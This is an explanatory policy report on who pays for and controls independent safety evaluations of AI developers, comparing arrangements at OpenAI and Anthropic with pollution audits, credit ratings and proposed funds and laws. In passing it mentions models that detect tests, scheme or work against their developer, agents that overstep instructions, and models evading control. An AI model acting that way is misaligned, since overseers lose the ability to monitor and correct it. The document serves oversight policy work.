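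The open letter goes further than either company's position. Its signatories, more than 200 by Reuters' later count, include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Besides the minimum conditions already described, it calls for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. As reported, those conditions would still allow an AI company to pay a fixed fee to an evaluator that had no other significant business with it.

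Apollo's agreement is more detailed than the companies' general statements. Apollo will publish two reports that include its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence that supports a conclusion, but it may not request a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

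Under an additional rule for interviews, Apollo can publish a claim made by an interviewee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo might be able to verify this from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI keep out of the report any event that left no record Apollo can see.

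The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had already shown how much access and editing can affect a report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, had agreed to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

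OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by the findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But changes in emphasis and tone can affect what readers remember, and a rule about confidential information doesn't cover those changes.

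### METR's report of 5 November

METR's study of research speed at Anthropic is the best public test so far of what happens when an evaluator has deep access and the company can remove evidence. Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended significantly on that material. METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

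METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see which kinds of evidence are missing but can't check whether that evidence supports the conclusion. METR also admits that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. A second opinion would be especially valuable here because another competent evaluator with the same access might have reached a different estimate.

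Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to achieve it and increase the risk that worried METR. His argument is reasonable for a report on this subject, but it would be weaker for one on, for example, how often a model ignores its users' instructions. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic also had a commercial reason to protect the information. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Readers can't tell how much each motive contributed.

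Even with these redactions, METR could publish details that Anthropic's public report had obscured. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement accurately described the central estimate, but many readers would have taken it to mean something well below 2.

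METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could have suspected that its wording was too reassuring, but could not have compared it with what the company had written privately.

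The study also made public some information about models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR identified three recent ones, whose training runs ended between July and October. Employees who used the most capable of them estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier for a previous model. Self-reports like these are poor measurements, but outsiders would not ordinarily have seen them.

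The study's headline figure was less surprising. Zvi points out that Anthropic's test scores had been rising at about 1.7 times the earlier rate, according to one of its system cards, and that METR's estimate with the unreleased models was 1.9. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, since METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The data on unreleased models and the comparison of the public and private reports were more valuable.

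### Whether access works like payment

The last step is renewal. OpenAI has called its agreements a first phase, and its agreement with Apollo lasts only four months, so OpenAI may be deciding whether to renew it at about the time Apollo publishes. This adds to the pressure, described earlier, to soften a bad finding.

Access resembles payment in this respect, and in one way it gives the company more power. An evaluator that loses a client or donor can look for another, but only Anthropic can offer access to its training records. Access puts less pressure on individual researchers, however, because METR's donors will pay their salaries whether or not Anthropic invites them back.

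The best evidence that this pressure affects reports comes from METR and Redwood, who wrote that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report. Their concern was partly for the public, which would learn less if companies stopped inviting evaluators. They didn't describe their decisions as a favour to OpenAI, though the effect on readers may be the same. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, similarly told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

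METR's history with Anthropic is evidence against the simple claim that a critical report ends the relationship. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the argument and a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. Three months later, METR began its eleven weeks at Anthropic with deeper access than before. McCandlish says the process started "earlier in the year", so Anthropic may have agreed to it before seeing the May review, but Anthropic didn't withdraw the invitation afterwards.

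Companies can influence the overall evidence by choosing which evaluators get access, even if every evaluator reports honestly, so examining one company's relationship with one evaluator can't rule out bias. Suppose that companies invite back 90% of mild evaluators after each round but only 60% of harsh ones, and that the two groups start out equally large. After four rounds, 66% of the mild evaluators and 13% of the harsh ones will still have access, a ratio of about five to one. Detecting this would require a record of which evaluators companies refused or did not invite back, and what those evaluators had reported.

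Embedded evaluation still has value despite the pressure on evaluators and this selection. Both bias reports in the company's favour, so a finding that embarrasses the company is more credible than one that reassures its customers. For this reason, METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration is strong evidence. Its agreement that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe may be just as well founded, but outsiders have to take more of it on trust. If Apollo reports that it found no sign of models working against OpenAI, readers will need to know which records OpenAI withheld and which employees Apollo asked to interview but could not.

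## What other industries show about paying the inspector

In an auditee-pays arrangement, the inspected company chooses its inspector and pays the bill. Anthropic has this arrangement with Accenture, as public companies do with the accountants who audit their books. In every audit market that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of when they wrote *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the inspected company hired the auditor directly.

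### How bias arises without a bribe

Suppose an inspector makes a profit of $10,000 a year from each client. Clients rehire a lenient inspector 90% of the time and a strict one 50% of the time. On average, the lenient inspector keeps a client for ten years and the strict one for two, so leniency earns an extra $80,000 per client. If a regulator has a 10% chance of ever catching the lenient inspector, the penalty has to exceed $800,000 per client for strictness to be more profitable.

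The market can favour leniency even if inspectors don't make this calculation, because strict inspectors lose clients, just as harsh embedded evaluators could lose access. A company can also ask several honest inspectors for a first opinion and hire the one with the mildest view. The final report will be too favourable, even though everyone involved was sincere. Brundage and colleagues add that an inspector's bias towards a client can be unconscious.

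Concern for reputation can restrain inspectors. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of credit ratings, describes the argument that investors' trust is worth more to a rating agency than any single fee. But reputation restrains inspectors only if the people who rely on their reports can tell when they were wrong, which may take years. The same study cites research that found ratings were higher when the rated company paid for them.

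Inspectors who are liable for their work risk losing their licence or paying for a lawsuit. Rotation limits how long an inspector may serve one client, which gives the inspector less reason to please that client, though a reputation for leniency can still attract the next one. During the debate over the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US audit reform of 2002, three former heads of the country's financial-markets regulator supported compulsory rotation, but Congress did not adopt it.

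Re-inspection makes the other penalties more effective. In the example above, if re-inspection raised the chance of catching a lenient inspector from 10% to 50%, a penalty of just over $160,000 would be enough.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures pollution. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor whose report was inaccurate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often skipped some measurements.

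The researchers worked with the state regulator to test a reform over two years on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the reform and left 240 under the old system. In the reformed group, they chose each plant's auditor at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.

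In the second year, auditors also earned more for accuracy, though average pay stayed the same. The half whose readings best matched the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for suspended particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Many auditors apparently wrote down a number just low enough to pass. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

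The reform reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Roughly 30% of the plants submitted no audit each year, which could distort the comparison. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of plants that reported, the reduction was 19 points.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the reform. The improvement therefore didn't depend on the reform attracting more honest firms.

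Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the overall effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11.

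The share of pollution readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Better reports thus reduced pollution mainly where a serious penalty was likely.

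Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the reform contributed, because they introduced the parts together and had too few plants to test each one separately. The parts also depend on each other. If auditors are paid more but nobody re-checks their work, they can take the money without doing better audits. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps auditors win business, even with re-checks. And an auditor assigned at random can't do the work properly if the fee doesn't cover the measurements.

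The best clue to the effect of any single part of the package is that reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. But the bonus started for all the reformed plants at once, so something else that changed at the start of that year could have contributed. The experiment is strong evidence for the whole package, but it does not show that central payment alone would have cut false reports by 80%, or even by half.

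The study also doesn't show that the inspected companies would accept a compulsory fee, since the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves. The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control. Duflo and colleagues estimate the benefits at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the re-checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

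### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A credit rating is a judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay, and a better rating lets a company borrow more cheaply. The US rating agency Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970. Its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974, then also began charging issuers. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this delay to study the effect of who pays, by comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. If borrowers had become safer, both agencies' ratings should have risen, so a change in the gap between them is better evidence of that effect than a change in S&P's ratings alone.

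While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, which closed the gap. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the rise lowered a bond's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving its issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The rise occurred only among bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating because their credit was weaker.

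The comparison is good evidence that payment changed the ratings, but not that it made them less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) suggests instead that companies share more private information with an agency they have hired. It found that the more optimistic ratings from agencies paid by issuers predicted higher future profits, and that these agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults. If S&P had simply sold better grades, its ratings should have become less useful to investors.

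Both effects could have occurred together. An agency that learns more about its clients can become more accurate overall and still favour the client in a doubtful case when the fee is large. The pattern Jiang and colleagues found fits favouritism, but private information may also matter most for companies with weak credit. Research on the 1970s therefore does not show whether investors would have been better off if S&P had continued to charge them.

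### The rating agencies before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate securities made from bundles of mortgages. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky home loans, and the ratings collapsed along with the housing market. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency in which the staff who monitored existing ratings were more accurate than the more business-oriented staff who issued them. The difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades, so the agency had the skill to issue more accurate ratings.

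Payment alone can't explain the failure, since Moody's and S&P had by then charged issuers for more than 30 years. *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, by Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, examines the allegation that Moody's loosened its standards to increase revenue after it went public in 2000. Its ratings afterwards became significantly more favourable than S&P's, for ordinary corporate bonds as well as complex securities. They were more favourable for clients with whom Moody's had a greater conflict of interest, and there was little evidence that the higher ratings were more informative.

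Issuers paid both agencies throughout, so Kedia and colleagues' comparison suggests that ownership also contributed to lenient ratings. Because their clients paid them, the agencies could earn more by being lenient, and outside shareholders may have given managers a stronger reason to do so. An inspector's ownership can therefore affect how strict it is, even when the source of its fees stays the same.

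Reformers also tried changing when issuers pay. Under a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general, the agencies had to charge for their ratings upfront. An agency paid in advance earns its fee even if it gives a low rating, but the issuer can still take its next security to another agency.

*Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes a conflict of interest that persisted after the financial crisis. It examines $900 billion of loans whose interest payments depend only on the borrower's credit rating. The borrower also pays the agency for that rating, so a downgrade can directly raise the interest bill of the agency's client.

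### Five ways to separate the payer from the inspector

Several existing schemes use money from companies but limit those companies' control over their inspectors. Kalkar and colleagues compare these schemes as possible models for AI. The table covers five of them, beginning with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors in the United States.

| Scheme | Who sets the payment | Who picks the inspector |
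|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | The PCAOB, with approval from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The PCAOB inspects audit firms, but companies still choose their own auditors |
| US drug-review fees | Congress, by law | Nobody has a choice, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does the review |
| UK "skilled person" reviews | Whoever appoints the reviewer agrees the price, and the inspected firm pays | The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the inspected firm |
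| Health Effects Institute | Its sponsors, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry | Independent committees evaluate the research |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | Meta helped choose the first members, and the board and its trustees choose later ones |

The PCAOB's fee pays for oversight of auditors, while audited businesses still pay for their own audits. The board registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects their work and disciplines them. According to a 2024 SEC notice, the law limits the fee to the budget expenses the board is allowed to recover. Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026* puts the 2026 fee at $306 million, of which public companies pay $280.3 million and brokers and dealers pay the rest. Companies that don't pay face legal action, so none can punish the board by withholding money.

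The government, however, can reduce the board's income and replace its members. In January 2026 the SEC approved a fee 18.4% lower than the year before and cut the board chair's pay by 52%, according to CFO Dive. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes SEC chairman Paul Atkins as saying that the fee "functions as a tax" on public companies. In its order, the SEC asked the board to keep looking for savings before the 2027 budget. The board expected to lose 47 staff during 2026, leaving 817.

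The SEC also appointed a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, who had held senior posts at EY, a large accounting firm of the kind the board inspects. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that boards have changed with administrations before. The smaller budget and the new chair's background don't prove that inspections have weakened. But even when an inspector no longer depends on individual companies, the officials who approve its fee can put pressure on it, and companies can lobby those officials.

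Drug companies have paid for the FDA's reviews since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992. They can't choose a more lenient reviewer, since the FDA alone decides whether a drug may go on sale. But the industry can influence the pace of review, because Congress has to renew the fees every five years, after the FDA negotiates terms with the industry, including targets for review speed. The FDA also relies on results from the companies' own clinical trials, so the fees can fund a thorough review of that evidence but don't by themselves produce independent evidence.

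In Britain, the FCA can require a bank or other financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The firm pays whether it or the FCA appoints the reviewer. A reviewer appointed by the FCA has less reason to please the firm, which might otherwise choose someone it expects to be sympathetic. Kalkar and colleagues point out that an AI version would need a defined threshold for ordering a review. If the regulator waits for signs of trouble, the review may come too late to prevent harm.

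The Health Effects Institute, which studies how air pollution affects health, gets its funding from both government and vehicle makers. It therefore doesn't depend entirely on the industry, though it would lose a large part of its income if either sponsor withdrew. Its research and review committees evaluate projects independently of the sponsors and of each other. The institute also has an easier task than most inspectors, because it doesn't decide whether a particular company's car may be sold. A finding about exhaust fumes affects all vehicle makers, so no single manufacturer has as much to gain from influencing it.

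Meta created the Oversight Board to hear appeals against its decisions to remove or keep posts on its social networks. It initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years, or about $22 million a year. The trust's legal entity holds the contracts with board members, and separate trustees must agree before anyone ends a member's contract early. Meta therefore can't take back the money or dismiss a member after an unwelcome decision. But the board depends entirely on Meta for further payments, so although members can ignore Meta's reaction to a ruling in the first year, the whole board has more reason to consider it as the money runs down.

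### What carries over to AI

An AI evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract has the same reason to be lenient as a Gujarat auditor. An outside body could choose the evaluator, fix the fee in advance and order re-checks. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms did much the same work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of the most advanced AI. Many evaluators also specialise, so a purely random draw could assign biologists to test a model for deception.

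AI evaluators also need time to learn a company's systems. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an inspector for longer than a year, so that new inspectors have to start over less often. This saves money, but it gives the inspector and the company more time to become close. A fixed term that can't be renewed would weaken one of the inspector's reasons to please the company.

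The ratings research suggests a risk in separating the inspector from the company too completely. Companies may give better information to an inspector they hired than to one appointed by somebody else. An independent AI evaluator therefore needs a right to see the company's records as well as a salary paid by someone else.

Unannounced checks may also work less well for AI. Gujarat's auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly just for that day. Surprise re-checks made this less useful. Surprising an AI developer may not be enough, because the model itself may detect the test.

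The largest difference is that alignment has no agreed measurement. Gujarat's auditors and re-checkers measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same equipment, and compared the results with a legal limit. Single readings varied, but a consistent gap between the two groups was strong evidence of false reporting. If one alignment evaluator reports that an agent oversteps its instructions in 4% of runs and another reports 12%, the first may have been lenient, or the second may have used more tempting scenarios or counted minor edits as violations.

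An accuracy bonus would be risky for the same reason. It would reward evaluators for agreeing with the re-checker, so an evaluator who found a new kind of misbehaviour could lose money because the re-checker had not looked for it.

Some alignment work is still easy to re-check. A second team can rerun a random fifth of the tasks on the same version of the model and grade them by the same written rule. This would expose an evaluator who invented results or left out bad runs, but not one who chose mild scenarios and reported every result truthfully. An auditor in Gujarat had much less room to be lenient in this way, because the rules already specified the pollutants and the limits. A re-checker of alignment work would also have to judge the choice of scenarios, and competent evaluators can honestly disagree about that.

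## Shared funds, compulsory fees and audit laws

A pooled fund collects money from several AI companies and spends it on testing through a body that none of them controls, so no company can take its money to a more lenient evaluator. AI developers have already tried a voluntary shared fund, and it stayed small.

### The voluntary AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with donors such as Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The fund totals a little over $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum then took over, so the companies' association now controls money meant partly for independent tests of their models.

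In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum named 11 new recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, to share more than $5 million, an average of about $450,000 each. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo Research, for work on detecting scheming by AI agents, and Faculty, which now leads Accenture's evaluation work at Anthropic. The rest of the money will go to narrow research projects. The Forum mentioned no new contributions.

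Spread over three years, $10 million is about $3.3 million a year, which is too little to test every release. METR alone told donors it could use more than four times that amount in 2026.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed that the Forum expand this fund into a larger AI Assessment Fund. Companies would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, then roughly $10 million to $50 million each. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and those who worked with a single company would have to rotate after a set period. An independent non-profit would run it, on the model of Meridian, which had already announced its closure when the proposal appeared. The plan relies on companies agreeing to join, and the history of the AI Safety Fund gives little reason to expect them to contribute enough.

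### How a compulsory fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues have published the most detailed design for a fund that developers would have to pay into by law. The fund would pay independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies licensed to check AI systems against stated requirements. They argue that developers should pay because developers profit from the risky product and know most about it, yet may spend too little on understanding the risk.

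A legislature would first have to make the fee compulsory, require payment in advance and give someone the power to pursue companies that don't pay. A company's fee would depend on the expected work, based on how many model families it has, how much they change, what access evaluators need and how complex the assessment is. A sliding scale would reduce the fee for smaller firms. A publicly accountable body would approve the fees and the budget, as the SEC does for the PCAOB.

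A fund administrator would hold the money. It would operate under the body that licenses IVOs but have its own governance, with no role for companies or IVOs. To bid for a job, an IVO would submit a plan stating the question, the model version, its methods and the evidence it needs. A committee of fixed-term members would reject technically weak plans, then compare the prices of the rest. If several IVOs qualified, the administrator would rotate the work or hold a competition. The company could object to an IVO with a documented conflict of interest or lack of skill, but could not pick a replacement.

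The administrator would pay in stages, for example when the IVO had collected its data, delivered evidence that others could inspect, and submitted its final report. The amount would not depend on whether the result was favourable or how many failures the IVO found, and the administrator would not see the findings. The licensing body would see them, and its quality reviews would influence which IVOs got more work. IVOs would therefore have a reason to please the licensing body, although that body, unlike a developer, would have no product to sell.

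An arbitrator would issue binding decisions on disputes over access. An IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Without that option, a company could pass by withholding records.

The company and the licensing body would get the full report, as would a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. Insurers and businesses that use the model would get the findings relevant to them. The public would get a short statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limitations, which is considerably less than METR's redacted report on Anthropic contained. Combined findings from many evaluations would be published without company names.

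The fund would divide its money into five accounts:

1. The evaluations themselves.
2. A protected reserve for replications, re-tests and incidents, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.
3. Open grants for shared methods, training and new evaluators, with the results available to all on equal terms.
4. Public reporting of combined findings.
5. Administration, security and appeals.

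Koivula and Tlaie's plan has no separate reserve for re-tests. This is a significant difference from the reform that worked in Gujarat, which included unannounced re-checks.

### How large the fee would have to be

Kalkar and colleagues don't say how much their fund would cost. Dividing a yearly budget by the companies' revenue gives a simple estimate of the burden. Axios reported in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither figure is audited. The two figures add up to about $135 billion.

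| Yearly budget | What it could pay for | Share of $135 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $8.7 million | The one-year budget worked out earlier, for 20 releases | 0.006% |
| $13.5 million | A small fund with a reserve | 0.01% |
| $60 million | Four evaluators with the budget METR wanted for 2026 | 0.04% |
| $400 million | The combined plans of Anthropic and Accenture | 0.3% |

A fee of 0.01% is one cent per $100 of revenue, and a fee of 0.3% is 30 cents. The last row covers only evaluation inside Anthropic. Adding a programme of the same size at OpenAI would double the fee to about 0.6%.

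The $13.5 million would just about cover the five accounts if evaluators tested from outside the companies. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of two months between releases at leading developers, or 30 releases a year for five developers. At the earlier estimate of $185,600 per release for runs and staff, testing would cost about $5.6 million a year. Repeating a fifth of that work, as in Gujarat, would add $1.1 million. After $5 million for new tests, the fund would have $1.8 million left for reporting and administration.

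These estimates depend on uncertain revenue figures. Annualised revenue scales up a recent month or quarter to a full year, so a fast-growing company will have earned less than that in the past twelve months. In August, press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at just over $40 billion. If we use $40 billion for OpenAI, the 0.01% fee would raise a total of $10.5 million, which is less than the budget above.

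What a fee is charged on matters more than its exact rate. OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their money from AI, but Google and Meta earn most of theirs from advertising. A fee on total revenue would charge Google for its search advertising, while a fee on AI revenue would let Google decide how much of its revenue to count as AI revenue.

Koivula and Tlaie instead chose capital spending as the basis for contributions. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of it for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware report that year. A 0.05% contribution on all of it would raise about $360 million, almost as much as the Anthropic and Accenture plans. But some of that spending is not on AI, and a developer that rents its computing from one of these companies would contribute little, however risky its models were.

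A fund could charge each developer a fixed amount per release and raise the rest as a percentage of revenue, because neither revenue nor capital spending measures how much testing a company's models need. But the fixed charge would need to stay small, or developers might avoid it by calling a new model an update.

### Insurers and customers as payers

Brundage and colleagues consider insurers natural employers of auditors, because an insurer loses money if an audit is too lenient. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could lower premiums for companies that pass a credible assessment. Either way, premiums would fund the testing, and no new public body would have to collect the money.

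However, an insurer saves nothing by preventing damage above its policy limit. Suppose a policy pays at most $100 million, and there is a 1% chance each year of an accident that causes $10 billion of damage. The insurer expects to lose $1 million a year. An audit that halved the chance of an accident would save the insurer $500,000 a year, so it wouldn't pay more than that. The same audit would save society $50 million a year on average, a hundred times as much. If courts didn't hold the developer liable, the insurer would save nothing.

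Koivula and Tlaie therefore want clear liability laws first, and admit that the global scale of some AI risks makes them harder to insure than car accidents. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require developers that sell to the state to have explicit cover for them. Having insurers pay for testing could work fairly well for ordinary business losses, such as an agent deleting a client's database, but the example suggests that they would pay for far too little testing for rare disasters.

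Brundage and colleagues also mention that business customers in high-stakes or regulated sectors could pay. A levy on all customers in a sector, such as hospitals, would stop them from waiting for one another to pay, but it would require collecting small sums from many organisations.

### Illinois: a compulsory audit by an auditor the developer chooses

Illinois is the first US state to require yearly outside audits of large AI developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the governor signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had laws requiring large developers to publish safety information, but neither requires such audits.

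The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. From 1 January 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance. Catastrophic risk means a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition also includes cases where a model evades the control of its developer or user.

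Illinois has made the audit compulsory but still lets the developer choose and pay the auditor. Payment can't depend on the result, the auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, and neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other. The act doesn't define that term, so it is unclear whether Accenture, which sells services built on Claude, could audit Anthropic. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $27 million from consulting for Enron and $25 million from auditing it, according to Brundage and colleagues. Kalkar and colleagues would bar IVOs from selling advice to companies they evaluate, but the Illinois act contains no such explicit ban.

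Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may remove trade secrets and material that could harm security, but must describe and justify what it removes. The state is also entitled only to a redacted version, so nobody outside the company and the auditor is sure to see the whole report. The report must include the audit's methods, the names of the people involved and any conflicts of interest, but not the price, so readers will still have trouble telling whether the developer paid for a thorough audit or a cheap one.

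From 2027, the act also requires each large developer to pay a yearly fee, its "pro rata share" of what it costs the state to administer the act. The fee funds the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which collects reports from developers, and none of it goes to auditors. But because the state will already be collecting money from the companies that would pay into an evaluation fund, a later law could increase the fee and let the agency hire the auditors.

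A developer that skips its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By a rough estimate, a serious audit would cost more than the maximum first penalty. The framework has to cover ten topics, and if each took as much work as METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic, which cost about $185,000 in salaries, the audit would cost about $1.85 million. Public embarrassment would probably do more than the penalty to deter a large company from skipping its audit.

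### Other laws and agreements

California chose a voluntary system. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a copy of the law signed in September, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop procedures and criteria for designating IVOs. (Kalkar and colleagues describe this as the deadline for the organisations to obtain their designation, but it applies to the agency.) The law explicitly does not require developers to hire an IVO. A developer that hires one may pay market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each year, the IVO must report to the state any changes in its funding that affect its independence.

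California encourages audits rather than requiring them. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is relevant evidence, although it doesn't decide the case. Connecticut, which approved a pilot programme in May 2026, also lets companies use a successful verification to support their defence in civil cases. These rules could persuade companies to pay for audits, but they also give companies a reason to prefer auditors who are likely to pass them.

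| Measure | Is an outside check compulsory? | Who controls the choice of evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 for large developers | The developer |
| California SB 813 | No | The state designates IVOs, and the company may hire one |
| California AB 1405 | No, but AI auditors must register by 2029 | The law creates a register |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | The state may approve up to five IVOs |
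| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Yes, every six months for very large developers | The US Department of Commerce would license IVOs |
| EU code of practice | Yes for companies that sign, if they can find a qualified assessor | The developer finds the assessor |
| White House accord | No, because the accord is voluntary | The companies are to use an external auditor |

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER AI Act in July 2026. Its IVOs would check whether developers were reducing catastrophic risks, and CAISI would write evaluation standards. Kalkar and colleagues describe the bill's provisions on licensing and the frequency of checks, but not who would pay. Licensing alone would not make evaluators financially independent of developers, since a developer could still choose the most lenient firm on the approved list.

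In the European Union, a developer may sign a code of practice to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories promise to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after release. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues noted that many developers had signed, though Meta and Chinese companies had not. They pointed out that the duty depends on the company finding a qualified assessor. A shortage of assessors could therefore excuse a company from evaluation, and the company has little reason to help end the shortage. The AI Office's power to evaluate models, described earlier, is a partial backstop because the office can appoint experts itself.

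An Associated Press report, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describes the White House accord of September 2026 as including commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Kalkar and colleagues object that the accord endorses self-regulation and could degrade independent verification. The accord has no legal force, so nobody can fine a company that breaks its promise. It also does not protect an auditor that loses its contract after a harsh report.

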